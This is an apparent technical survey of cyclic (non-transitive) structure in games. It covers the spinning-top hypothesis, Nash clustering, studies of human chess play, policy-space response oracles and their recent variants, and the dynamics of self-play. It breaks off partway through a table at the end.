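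They argue that a game worth playing must reward practice, so stronger players must generally beat weaker ones. A good game also allows different styles that counter one another, such as chess openings that do well against some replies and badly against others. They expect style to matter less and less among the strongest players, which makes the top narrow. The bottom is narrow because players there are trying to lose, and there are few ways to lose to everybody.

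For the wide middle they have a theorem. They call a game *n*-bit communicative if each player can send the other *n* bits of information through its moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. In any such game, take any table of wins, draws and losses for 2ⁿ players (rounded down to a whole number), as long as one player's win is the other's loss. The game then contains strategies that produce exactly that table. The proof tells you how to build them:

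1. Give each strategy a number.
2. Have each strategy use its opening moves to signal its own number, while it reads the opponent's.
3. Have both strategies look up their result in the table and play to bring it about, which means that one of them may have to lose on purpose.

Tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative, so for any 47-by-47 table of wins and losses, it has 47 strategies whose results match the table. If the table is cyclic, those strategies form a cycle. In Go, each player can take one half of the board and fill its 180 points in any order, using the order to identify its strategy. There are 180! possible orders, which is more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. At the end only the centre point is empty, and Black either resigns or plays there, depending on the result in the table. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Ten minutes of StarCraft, at 60 actions per second and one bit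 per action, allow 36,000 bits of communication.

These numbers are lower bounds. Rock-paper-scissors is 0-bit communicative, because the first move ends the game, and it still has a cycle of three.

The theorem shows that enormous cycles exist, but not what share of strategies belong to one or whether a learning program that is trying to win will ever encounter them. The proof relies on strategies that fill half the Go board with a code and then resign on cue, which Czarnecki and colleagues say people are unlikely to use. The proof also works for any table of results, so it can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ Go strategies in a strict ranking with no cycles.

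The narrow top also has some theoretical support. Czarnecki and colleagues recalculated the bound for tic-tac-toe with strategies that search a fixed number of moves ahead. The guaranteed length of the cycles fell rapidly as the search got deeper, because a player who has already worked out the best move has less freedom to send signals.

### Layers and Nash clusters

If a game has this shape, a learner could get past the wide part by keeping enough different opponents. The argument is easiest to follow in a layered game, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose a population has at least as many members as the largest layer, and each newcomer must beat every current member. A newcomer can't come from below the highest layer represented, because it would lose to the members there. It can come from that same layer,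 but only a limited number of times in a row before nothing in the layer beats every member. After that, any newcomer must come from a higher layer.

Real games aren't this tidy, because a weak player sometimes has the one trick that beats a strong one. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore use a looser grouping called Nash clustering. It works on any payoff table, for example this one:

| | Expert | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Novice |
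|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert** | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Rock** | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Novice** | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

1. Find the Nash equilibrium of the whole table. Expert beats everyone, so the equilibrium is to play Expert every time, and Expert is the first cluster.
2. Remove Expert and find the equilibrium of what is left. It plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Novice loses to this mixture by a third of a point per game, so it has no place in it. The second cluster is rock, paper and scissors.
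3. Remove those three. Novice is the third cluster.

The clusters have sizes 1, 3 and 1, which is a very small version of the spinning-top shape. When a table has several equilibria, the method picks the one that spreads its weight most evenly, so the answer is unique.

Novice beats scissors even though it is in a lower cluster. But the ordering does guarantee that a higher cluster as a whole never loses to a lower one, as measured by relative population performance.

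This is also why a population should cover a whole cluster. If a learner's only opponent is scissors, Novice counts as an improvement, and training goes backwards. If its opponents are rock, paper and scissors, only Expert beats all three. The general proof is that a cluster's equilibrium mixture at least ties with everything in its own cluster and in every lower one. A newcomer that beats each member of the cluster also beats every mixture of them, including the equilibrium mixture, so it must come from a higher cluster.

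The guarantee applies if the learner finds a new strategy that beats every strategy in the population, but such a strategy may not exist. Suppose a game has a strong and a weak rock-paper-scissors trio, and each strong strategy beats two of the weak ones and loses to the third. The strong trio is better as a group, but none of its members beats all three weak strategies, so a population made up of the weak trio would be stuck. Nobody can work out how large the clusters of a big game are without going through the entire game, which would make learning unnecessary.

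### Nine games and a thousand agents

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the spinning-top shape in nine games. Eight were board games: tic-tac-toe, its variant in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor, each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The ninth was StarCraft II.

Even tic-tac-toe has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently, so the researchers had to take a sample. For each board game, they built 2,000 agents from standard search programs, varying their strength through the search depth, from zero to nine moves ahead, or the number of simulated games. They made 50 versions of each setting with different random seeds. Some agents searched for moves that would lose, so that the sample included very weak play. Every pair played twice, once from each side. Removing agents with identical results left about 1,000 per game. In all nine games, the Nash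 clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the weakest and strongest play.

They then used the payoff tables to simulate learning. The population started with the *k* weakest agents in the table. In each round, the program replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. This "pessimistic oracle" represents a learning algorithm that makes the smallest improvement it can find.

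Small populations cycled. Somewhat larger ones improved at first, then got caught in a cycle among stronger strategies. Once the population size *k* passed a critical value, which differed from game to game, training reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. Two artificial games behaved as theory predicts. A population of one was enough in a game that follows Elo's formula, but no population was large enough in the disc game.

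The simulation doesn't directly test the theorem about clusters, because the theorem requires a newcomer that beats every member, while the simulated newcomer only had to win on average. Under this looser rule, the population of weak rock-paper-scissors players wouldn't get stuck, since each strong strategy beats them on average. The rule can also let in a newcomer that exploits most of the population but loses badly to the rest. The critical sizes are therefore experimental findings about these particular tables.

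Czarnecki and colleagues' practical conclusion is still plausible. An agent that starts with a search procedure, or by imitating human games, begins high in the spinning top, where the clusters are smaller, so it should need fewer opponents than one that starts by moving at random.

### Does the shape come from the games?

The way the agents were made could explain part of the pattern. If an agent's search didn't reach the end of the game, it picked its move at random, according to its seed, so fifty shallow searchers with different seeds are quite different players. But tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so an agent that looks nine moves ahead searches the whole game. All fifty seeds should then give the same player, and removing duplicates leaves one. The sample therefore gets less varied as the agents get stronger, regardless of the full game's structure.

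The full game of tic-tac-toe may have a wide top by this measure, because cluster size counts strategies that merely draw with each other as well as strategies that form cycles. All the strategies that never lose draw with one another, and a rule that spreads weight as evenly as possible puts all of them in the first cluster. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can make the top heavier than necessary.

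An appendix to "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" presents a simple model of games of skill. Each imaginary strategy has a skill drawn from a bell curve, and the payoff between two strategies is their difference in skill plus random noise for that pair. The model has no board or rules, but it still produces a spinning top. Most strategies have middling skill, so the noise creates the most cycles there, among strategies that are nearly equal. This means the shape can appear wherever average players outnumber very good and very bad ones, so we learn little about what makes chess or Go special by finding it there.

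One game in their paper avoids the sampling problem because it is small enough to examine completely. Two players take turns with a single bit that both can see. On each turn a player flips the bit, leaves it alone or ends the game by naming its value, and naming it correctly wins. With three turns each, there are only 161 strategies. The theorem guarantees a cycle of only four, but the game has hundreds of rock-paper-scissors loops, and its Nash clusters reach a size of 40 in the middle. Because no sampling was involved, this is good evidence that sequential games can have this shape, although Czarnecki and colleagues designed the game for this purpose.

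The StarCraft result needs the most caution because its 900 agents came from AlphaStar's training league. All the later agents had trained to beat the early ones, which had never trained to defend themselves, so the early agents looked like players who were trying to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues say the result shows the geometry of AlphaStar's training, and not necessarily that of StarCraft II.

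Some games, such as Colonel Blotto, clearly don't fit the pattern. In Blotto, each player divides soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever has more soldiers on a field wins it. With ten soldiers and five fields, there are 1,001 ways to do this. The clusters keep growing as strategies get stronger, because a good player has to randomize over more and more arrangements to stay unpredictable. Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with three cards, looks similar.

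Czarnecki and colleagues reply that researchers invented these games to study them, and that people don't play them for fun. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since any game that doesn't fit can be counted as one that people don't really enjoy. Poker is still a problem for the hypothesis, because millions of people enjoy it and playing it well requires bluffing with the right frequencies. That need to mix strategies is what widens the top in Blotto. Nothing is hidden in any of the eight board games in the experiment. A better guess may be that the top narrows in games of perfect information, where a single unmixed strategy can be unbeatable, and that it needn't narrow in games where players have to be unpredictable.

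### Human players

Search programs may not play like people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, studied human games from two chess servers, Lichess and FICS. They cite over a billion games, but for Lichess they used a sample of 120,000 games a month, or about 11.5 million from 2013 to 2020.

They grouped players by rating and treated each group as one strategy. The payoff between two groups was the average result of the games between them, with both colours weighted equally. They measured non-transitivity by the size of the Nash clusters and by the number of rock-paper-scissors loops passing through each group. Both measures peaked between ratings of 1300 and 1700 in every year and on both servers. In the same kind of learning simulation, populations of 50 or more converged.

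This looks like a clear confirmation, but the method has three weaknesses:

- When there were no games between two groups, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the result that Elo's formula predicts. Elo's predictions never contain a cycle. Gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, so the method itself may help to narrow the two ends.
- Neighbouring groups are almost equally strong, so luck can decide which of them comes out ahead. If two groups are 10 rating points apart and have played 100 games, the weaker one will be ahead nearly 40% of the time. Accidental wins like this can create loops in a perfectly transitive game.
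- Everyone with a similar rating counts as the same strategy. If attacking players rated 1500 tend to lose to defensive players rated 1500, the averages will hide it.

Running the same analysis on results simulated from the ratings alone would show how much of the spinning top comes from the method.

Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck between 1300 and 1700 because there are so many counter-strategies to learn at that level. But most players are in that range, and a rating system based on relative results will always have most of its players somewhere in the middle. Their advice to train chess programs with large and diverse populations has even weaker support, because their figure of 50 refers to groups of human players, and AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without such a population.

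Bertrand and colleagues looked at individual players instead of groups. They used 4.7 million Lichess games from August 2019 to May 2020 between strong players (one rated above 2400 and the other above 2200). To limit the effect of luck, they kept only pairs who had played each other many times. The main component of the results was strongly transitive with 60 or 70 games per pair and fully transitive with more than 80. Because the signs of non-transitivity faded with more games per pair, some of the apparent cycling in game records may be noise.

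This finding doesn't refute the spinning top hypothesis, which predicts few cycles among players as strong as those studied. The finding also covers only the largest component of the results, so smaller cyclic components may remain. No similar analysis exists for players rated 1500, who rarely play the same opponent 80 times.

In StarCraft, the results of 1.7 million tournament games remained less transitive than those in chess, even for pairs of players with more than 200 games. The analysis pooled each player's games across the game's three "races" (armies with different units). Pooling would hide any cycles that come from matches between particular races, so StarCraft may be more cyclic than these figures indicate.

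The third study of human play, *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), applied Sanjaya and colleagues' method to just over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from the website PlayOK. It again found the most non-transitivity at middling ratings. Li, Xiong and colleagues also filled gaps in the data with Elo's predictions, and they must have had many more gaps to fill. With 50 rating groups, for example, 10,000 games would average about eight per pair of groups.

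Li and colleagues also report a cycle among agents from a single self-play run. They took three successive versions of an AlphaZero-style Xiangqi program and had each pair play at least 100 games. The first beat the second with a probability of 0.62, the second beat the third with 0.54, and the third apparently beat the first with 0.63 (the paper's text names the wrong pair for this last result). These results fit the pattern that ordinary self-play is supposed to risk, in a game with no hidden information. But the evidence that the second version beats the third is weak. If two players were equally good, a given one would score 54 or better out of 100 about a quarter of the time, so a few hundred more games between these two versions could confirm the cycle or make it disappear.

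More evidence of this kind would be useful, because human games may be a poor guide to what happens in training. People who play to win and learn from each other seldom use a strategy that beats one opponent but is terrible in general, while a learning algorithm will use one if it raises the score. Czarnecki and colleagues make this point with the example of OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2 that human players found ways to exploit, and argue that cycles can cause far more problems for algorithms than for people.

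## How do policy-space response oracles build a population of strategies?

Learning algorithms fall into cycles that human players mostly avoid, so they need to train against varied opponents. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a general method for building a population of such opponents. It stores every policy it trains, computes how to mix the stored policies, and trains the next policy against that mixture. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced PSRO in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which combined deep reinforcement learning with two older game-theory methods, fictitious play and double oracle.

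### Fictitious play and double oracle

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages approach a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

The guarantee covers only the averages, so the latest strategy can keep cycling, as the champions did in the hall of fame on rock-paper-scissors. Convergence can also be slow. If the pattern in that example continues, the exploitability of an equal mixture of the whole hall takes about 6,700 generations to fall below 0.01 and stay there.

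Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, computes best responses to an equilibrium instead of an average. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response. The algorithm keeps a short list of strategies for each player and finds a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies. The oracle then searches the full game for each player's best response to that equilibrium, and the algorithm adds these responses to the lists. It stops when neither response earns its player more than the equilibrium strategy does.

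At that point, the small game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game, because no player could gain by switching to another strategy, on or off the lists. If the number of strategies is finite, the algorithm must stop, for the same reason that Nash memory does. Nash memory works in much the same way but can use an evolutionary search in place of the oracle.

### The algorithm

In a large game, nobody can list the strategies or compute an exact best response. PSRO therefore treats each trained network as one strategy and uses reinforcement learning as the oracle:

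1. Start with one policy per player, such as moving at random.
2. Let the stored policies play each other, and record the average results in a payoff table, called the meta-game.
3. Turn the table into a mixture of policies for each player. The rule that does this is called the meta-strategy solver.
4. For each player, train a new policy. Before every training game, draw the opponent's policy from its mixture.
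5. Add the new policies, play the games needed to fill the new cells of the table, and go back to step 3.

The opponents in step 4 don't learn, so the new policy faces a fixed environment and any standard reinforcement learning method can train it. The oracle can also use a different method, such as the language model in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which writes the policies as programs.

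Here is PSRO on rock-paper-scissors, with exact best responses and a solver that finds the Nash equilibrium of the table:

| Stored policies | Nash mixture | Its exploitability | Best response to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Paper | 1 | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | None |

The exploitability of the Nash mixture doesn't improve until the last strategy is added, but the population improves before that. After the first round, PSRO could have played a mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper, which has an exploitability of only 1/3. The Nash solver instead put all its weight on paper, because paper beats rock and the table didn't yet include scissors.

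Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the stored policies can reach. Here it falls from 1 to 1/3 to 0. Like relative population performance, it can't get worse when PSRO adds a policy.

### Choosing the mixture

Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods are PSRO with different solvers:

| Where the solver puts the weight | Resulting method | Policies collected in rock-paper-scissors |
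|---|---|---|
| All on the newest stored policy | Basic self-play | Rock, paper, scissors, rock, and so on |
| Equally on all stored policies | Fictitious play | Rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, and so on |
| On a Nash equilibrium of the table | Double oracle | Rock, paper, scissors, then it stops |

If the solver instead puts all the weight on the opponent's policy that is still in training, the result is independent reinforcement learning, in which the players learn at the same time. AlphaStar uses another rule, which favours opponents that are hard for the learner to beat.

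Fictitious play uses most of its training runs to produce copies of policies it already has. The Nash solver avoids this, but in the second round above it puts all the weight on paper, so scissors never meets rock during training. In a larger game, a policy trained this way may play badly in any situation that the equilibrium policies don't lead to.

As a compromise, Lanctot and colleagues guarantee every policy a minimum weight. The solver that worked best for them in Leduc poker adjusts the weights step by step according to

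d*x*ₖ/d*t* = *x*ₖ [(*Ay*)ₖ − *x*ᵀ*Ay*].

Here *x*ₖ is the weight of policy *k*, (*Ay*)ₖ is what that policy earns against the opponent's mixture *y*, and *x*ᵀ*Ay* is what the whole mixture earns. A policy gains weight when it earns more than the whole mixture. If a weight falls below the minimum, the solver raises it. Exploitability was lowest when these minimums added up to 40% of the total weight, which would guarantee each of ten policies at least 4%.

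To test whether mixing opponents helps, Lanctot and colleagues used a laser-tag game in which two agents score by hitting each other with light beams. They trained several pairs in the same way, by independent reinforcement learning, and then matched agents from different pairs. The average combined score fell by 34% on the easiest map and 72% on the hardest. With a parallel version of PSRO, it fell by only 6% and 15%. The larger drops show how closely the independent learners had adapted to their training partners, although a combined score doesn't measure how well either agent competes.

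The results in Leduc poker were mixed. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of neural fictitious self-play, but then it levelled off, and the older method ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suspect this is because PSRO draws one whole policy at the start of a game, whereas neural fictitious self-play learns how to mix actions at each decision. PSRO did win more than the older method against a set of fixed opponents.

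### When does PSRO reach an equilibrium?

In a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, PSRO with exact best responses and a Nash solver is double oracle, so it always reaches an equilibrium. Reinforcement learning only approximates best responses. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) proved in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* that if every response earns within *ε* of the best possible payoff, no player can gain more than *ε* by deviating from the final mixtures. But nobody knows *ε* in a large game. If training fails to find a policy that beats the mixture, PSRO can stop even though such a policy exists.

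Having a finite number of strategies also doesn't help much when there are something like 10⁵⁶⁷ of them, as in tic-tac-toe. Lanctot and colleagues hoped that PSRO would need only a small fraction of them, since there is evidence that equilibria in many games mix few strategies. But even an equilibrium that mixes few strategies can take a long time to find.

Suppose two players each name a number from 1 to 100. A number exactly one higher than the opponent's wins 1 point, and any other higher number wins 0.1, except that 100 wins 0.6 against everything below it. The game has no cycles, and the solution is to say 100. Starting from 1, PSRO with a Nash solver adds 2, because 2 earns 1 point against 1. The Nash mixture then puts all its weight on 2, so PSRO adds 3, and it reaches 100 only after adding every number in between. A solver that weighted the strategies equally would find 100 in the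 second round, since against an equal mixture of 1 and 2 the number 3 earns 0.55 and 100 earns 0.6.

Weighting all stored policies equally also works badly in some games. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same is true of every solver that uses only the results between stored policies. For any such solver, starting strategy and number of strategies *N*, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all *N* strategies first. The game can also be built so that some other solver, which has to know the full game, needs at most two more additions than the number of strategies in the equilibrium. These are worst cases built to defeat a particular solver, so PSRO may do much better in ordinary games.

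Even when PSRO is on its way to an equilibrium, it can get worse before it gets better. Suppose B beats A by 0.1, C beats B by 1, and A beats C by 1:

| Stored policies | Nash mixture | Its exploitability | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A, B | B | 1 | 0.05 |
| A, B, C | 10/21 A, 10/21 B, 1/21 C | 0 | 0 |

Stopping training after the second round would leave a far worse strategy than the one PSRO started with. This matters because training on a large game always stops early.

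Anytime PSRO, a variant that McAleer and colleagues published in 2022, is designed to prevent this. It adjusts the mixture while the best response trains against it, searching for the mixture that is least exploitable in the full game. In the example, the mixture's exploitability would fall from 0.10 to 0.05 and then to 0. When the best responses are learned, the method can only estimate which mixture is least exploitable.

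### Training for diversity

With a Nash solver, PSRO stops once some mixture of the stored policies is unexploitable. Balduzzi and colleagues see this as a failure. In the disc game, rock, paper and scissors policies close to the centre already form an unexploitable mixture, so PSRO stops before finding the versions further out, which exploit mistakes better.

Their alternative, the rectified Nash response, trains every policy that has weight in the Nash mixture, but only against the policies in the mixture that it beats or ties. Rock, for example, trains against scissors but not against paper. In the disc game this pushes all three policies outward, so their wins become more decisive. Training each policy against the one it loses to would push them inward, because training rock to do better against paper makes it more like scissors.

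The quantity that this procedure increases is called effective diversity:

*d* = Σᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ max(*A*ᵢⱼ, 0),

where *p*ᵢ is the weight of policy *i* in the Nash mixture and *A*ᵢⱼ is what it earns against policy *j*. For ordinary rock-paper-scissors *d* is 1/3. If each winning move earned only 0.1, it would be 1/30.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared methods on Colonel Blotto, with ten coins and three areas, and on differentiable Lotto, a similar game with continuous choices. Each method could train the same number of responses. Rectified Nash had higher relative population performance than the plain Nash solver, equal weights and self-play in both games. Self-play came last, but was represented only by its final agent. When Balduzzi and colleagues included all its agents, it slightly outperformed the plain Nash solver and equal weights in Blotto. In that game, keeping old agents seems to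 have mattered more than choosing opponents carefully. This version of Blotto has only 66 possible allocations, so the result is weak evidence about larger games.

Ignoring weaknesses can also prevent PSRO from finding the equilibrium. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, fire, that beat each of the other three by 0.3, the equilibrium would be to play fire every time. Starting from rock, the rectified method adds paper and then scissors, since each earns a full point against the previous move. Rock then trains against rock and scissors. Another rock averages 0.5 against those two and fire averages only 0.3, so the best response is a copy of rock. In the same way, paper produces another paper and scissors another scissors. The method keeps adding copies and never adds fire. The plain Nash solver leads to fire immediately, because fire beats the Nash mixture of rock, paper and scissors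 by 0.3, while those three moves all average zero against it.

The failure follows from the formula for *d*, which gives an effective diversity of zero to a population whose equilibrium is to play fire every time, but 1/3 to a population of rock, paper and scissors. The method therefore favours a population that cycles over one that contains the solution. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a related problem, in which every policy has some weakness and the population fills up with specialists that each exploit one of those weaknesses.

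Later variants still train each new policy to beat the mixture, but add a bonus for being different. The policy maximises its payoff plus *λ* times a diversity score, where *λ* sets the size of the bonus. Some variants reward policies for getting different results against the stored policies, and others for choosing different moves. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) favour rewarding different moves, arguing that getting different results doesn't necessarily bring the population closer to an equilibrium.

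### Choosing what to add

Four papers from 2026 each change a different part of PSRO. Their tests all use small games, mostly Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel, a game in which players bid the cards in their hands for a series of prizes.

Zhang and colleagues change how PSRO decides which policy to add. Their method, Global PSRO, trains responses to several mixtures in each round, one from an ordinary solver and the others drawn at random. It then estimates the population exploitability after adding each response, and keeps the response that lowers it most. It also keeps the strongest opponent found while making that estimate. To limit computation, a single network plays all the candidate responses, with the mixture it should respond to as an extra input.

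The number game shows why random mixtures can help. When PSRO has stored 1 and 2, the best response to a mixture of them is 100 if the weight on 1 is between 0.44 and 0.6. A random mixture has about a 16% chance of falling in that range. With ten random mixtures, the chance that at least one does is 82%.

The largest test was Goofspiel with 13 cards. The table shows the estimated population exploitability after a quarter of the training and at the end:

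| Method | 38.4 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO with Nash solver | 0.411 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.369 | 0.230 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Nash solver with a bonus for different moves | 0.494 | 0.211 |
| Equal weights with a bonus for different moves | 0.341 | 0.149 |
| Best rival at the end (NeuPL, which also shares one network) | 0.212 | 0.132 |
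| Global PSRO | 0.160 | 0.046 |

Global PSRO had surpassed ordinary PSRO's final result after a quarter of the training, even counting the steps it spent evaluating candidates. The comparison with NeuPL suggests that sharing a network doesn't account for the whole gain. In smaller games, Global PSRO did clearly worse when Zhang and colleagues made it pick a candidate at random, so the selection step matters.

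These numbers are noisy estimates from learned opponents, because an exact calculation would take too much computation. Between 77 and 96 million steps, Global PSRO's estimate rose from 0.056 to 0.084, though the true value can't rise as the population grows. An error of about 0.03 is still much smaller than its final lead over NeuPL. In Kuhn poker, where the stored policies soon cover most of the game, Global PSRO had no advantage over the Nash solver.

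In the same table, Anytime PSRO was far ahead of ordinary PSRO early on but ended level with it. The diversity bonus helped with equal weights but not with the Nash solver.

### Making each round cheaper

Ordinary PSRO trains each player's response in separate games. In Bighashdel and colleagues' Leduc experiments, this took 10,000 games per player in each of 100 rounds, or two million in total. They cut this to one million by having both players use their current mixtures and computing both responses from the same set of games. The reduction would be larger with more players.

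This worked in Kuhn poker, but progress stalled in Leduc. A good response often makes moves that the current mixture rarely makes, so the shared games contain little information about them. Bighashdel and colleagues fixed this by letting each player follow its unfinished response half the time while collecting the games. With half the games, the result was nearly as accurate as ordinary PSRO. Going back to separate training in every tenth round closed the remaining gap and brought the total to about 1.1 million games.

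Their theory doesn't explain this success. In it, if players depart from their mixtures with probability *δ*, the final error grows by at most 2*Rδ*, where *R* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At *δ* = 0.5 this bound equals *R*, and no player can gain more than *R* by deviating anyway, so the bound gives no information. The evidence is therefore experimental, from three runs per method on the two poker games and three simple simulated environments.

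Filling the payoff table can take even longer than training. If *N* players each have *M* policies after adding one, PSRO has to fill *M*ᴺ − (*M* − 1)ᴺ new cells. With four players and ten policies each, that is 3,439 cells. At 1,000 games per cell, filling them takes 3.4 million games, while training one response takes about 10,000.

Liu and colleagues remove this step. They estimate the table from games that the new policy plays during its own training, and they store only a limited number of policies (30 worked well). When the store is full, their method sorts the policies into Nash clusters and discards the policy with the least weight in the lowest cluster. Ordinary PSRO took 2.58 times as long as their method in Leduc poker, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. Their method also reached lower exploitability in the two-player games.

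However, if PSRO discards policies, it may have to find the same one again, as Nash memory could when its store was full. The table is also approximate, because it includes games that policies played before they had finished learning. Exploitability took too much computation to calculate for three-player Goofspiel, so Liu and colleagues used TrueSkill ratings, which depend on the opponents included.

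The remaining paper changes how the solver treats newcomers. Many solvers don't calculate an equilibrium exactly but learn it over many rounds, multiplying each strategy's weight by *e*^(*ηu*) when it earns *u*, where *η* sets the speed of learning. When a new strategy arrives, an earlier method called online double oracle makes all the weights equal again, which throws away what the solver has learned. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, instead give the newcomer the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. After *τ* rounds, this is

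*w* = *e*^(*ητū*),

where *ū* is what the newcomer earns against the average of the opponent's past play. The solver therefore needs to remember only that average, not every past round. If two existing strategies have weights of 2 and 1 and the newcomer's weight is 3, the solver plays them 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 of the time. A reset would give each of them 1/3.

In Kuhn poker, this method found the strategies needed for an equilibrium after about 20 best-response searches, while the version that resets needed about 55. It also did well in Leduc when the responses were exact. Wang and colleagues then made the responses imperfect, for example by replacing 10% of a strategy's choices with random moves. With these responses, the method's average play in Leduc and four-card Goofspiel was more exploitable than with a reset, probably because the solver gave too much weight to early, unreliable results.

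Reducing the influence of the past fixed this, but the right amount varied from game to game, and Wang and colleagues chose it after seeing the results. Anyone using reinforcement learning as the oracle would get imperfect responses and have to choose the amount in advance.

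## When does plain self-play work without a population?

PSRO needs a full training run for every policy it adds to its population, but some programs have become very strong by playing only against their current selves. In backgammon, features of the game seem to have kept the learner from getting stuck. In games with hidden information, plain self-play tends to circle the equilibrium, but a small change to the learning rule can make it spiral inwards.

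### Backgammon and its dice

Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon was a neural network that estimated the chance of winning from any backgammon position. It played both sides, and after each roll of the dice it chose the move that led to the position with the best estimate. It then shifted its estimate for the previous position a little towards its estimate for the new one, or towards the actual result at the end of the game. Later versions, which also used hand-designed inputs and looked slightly further ahead, played about as well as the best humans.

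Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that much of TD-Gammon's success was due to the game of backgammon itself. They tried a far cruder learning method, in which a champion network played a slightly mutated copy of itself. When the copy won, the champion's weights moved slightly towards the copy's. This produced a decent backgammon player, though one much weaker than TD-Gammon.

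Their explanation is that mediocre stable states are hard to sustain in backgammon. Such a state lasts only while both players keep repeating play that suits them both, and the dice lead them into positions neither chose. Until late in the game, one lucky roll can also turn a losing position into a winning one, so a weaker player sometimes wins and the results stay informative. Backgammon also has no draws for the players to settle for.

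Plain self-play may not need dice to work, since AlphaZero learned chess and Go, which have none, although its training added random noise to its choice of moves. But in backgammon, chess and Go, players can see the whole position, so none of these games requires bluffing.

### Why learning goes round in circles

When players move at the same time or hide information from each other, the learner usually has to find the right probability for each move. The simplest example is matching pennies, in which each of two players shows heads or tails. The first wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't. Let *x* be the first player's chance of showing heads minus its chance of showing tails, and let *y* be the same for the second player. The first player's average payoff is then *xy*, and the equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0.

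Suppose each player keeps adjusting its own number in the direction that raises its payoff. The rates of change are

*x*′ = *y* and *y*′ = −*x*.

If the second player leans towards heads, the first moves towards heads, then the second moves towards tails, and so on. The squared distance from the equilibrium, *x*² + *y*², changes at a rate of 2*xy* − 2*xy* = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it.

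A computer has to take steps of some size *h*. Each step replaces *x* with *x* + *hy* and *y* with *y* − *hx*, which multiplies the distance from (0, 0) by √(1 + *h*²). At *h* = 0.1 the distance doubles about every 139 steps, until *x* or *y* reaches −1 or 1, where that player always shows the same side. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it.

Replicator dynamics, the rule that Lanctot and colleagues adapted for their best solver, also produces loops. *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium*, by Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, showed that play can drift away from the equilibrium if both players react to the previous round. In their version of matching pennies, each player has four probabilities of showing heads, one for each possible outcome of the last round. These probabilities follow nearly closed loops at first, but the loops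 break up because the probabilities affect one another.

In *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium* (2023), play converged to equilibrium when only one player had a memory. The player with the memory learns to exploit the other's departures from equilibrium, so the other does best by returning to it. The paper proves convergence only for two-action games and for play that starts close to certain equilibria, but simulations with more actions and longer memories gave similar results.

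### The average strategy and the latest one

Over a full lap of the circle, the players' average position is the centre. A learner's average strategy can therefore approach the equilibrium while its latest strategy never does, as in fictitious play. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for solving games like poker when they are small enough to store in full, reduces the regret at each decision separately. Its convergence guarantee also covers only the average strategy.

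An average is awkward to use when the strategies are neural networks. The designer has to keep all the old networks and draw one for each game, or train another network to imitate them. Averaging their weights isn't equivalent, because a network's choices don't change in proportion to its weights. Using only the latest network would be simpler if it were good enough.

### A pull towards the centre

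Regularisation, in this setting, means pulling each player towards a reference strategy, such as choosing at random. In matching pennies, a pull of strength *α* towards the centre changes the equations to

*x*′ = *y* − *αx* and *y*′ = −*x* − *αy*.

The squared distance now changes at a rate of −2*α*(*x*² + *y*²), so after time *T* the distance has been multiplied by *e*^(−*αT*), and the latest strategy itself converges. With steps of 0.1, a pull of 0.1 halves the distance about every 139 steps, whereas without the pull the distance doubled. A pull below about 0.05 is too weak for steps of this size, and the players still spiral outwards.

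Here the pull has no cost, because the reference strategy happens to be the equilibrium. Suppose the payoff were (*x* − 0.5)*y*, which puts the equilibrium at *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0, and the pull were still towards zero. Play would then settle somewhere else:

| Strength of pull | Where play settles (*x*, *y*) | Distance from the true equilibrium | Time to halve the distance to the settling point |
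|---|---|---|---|
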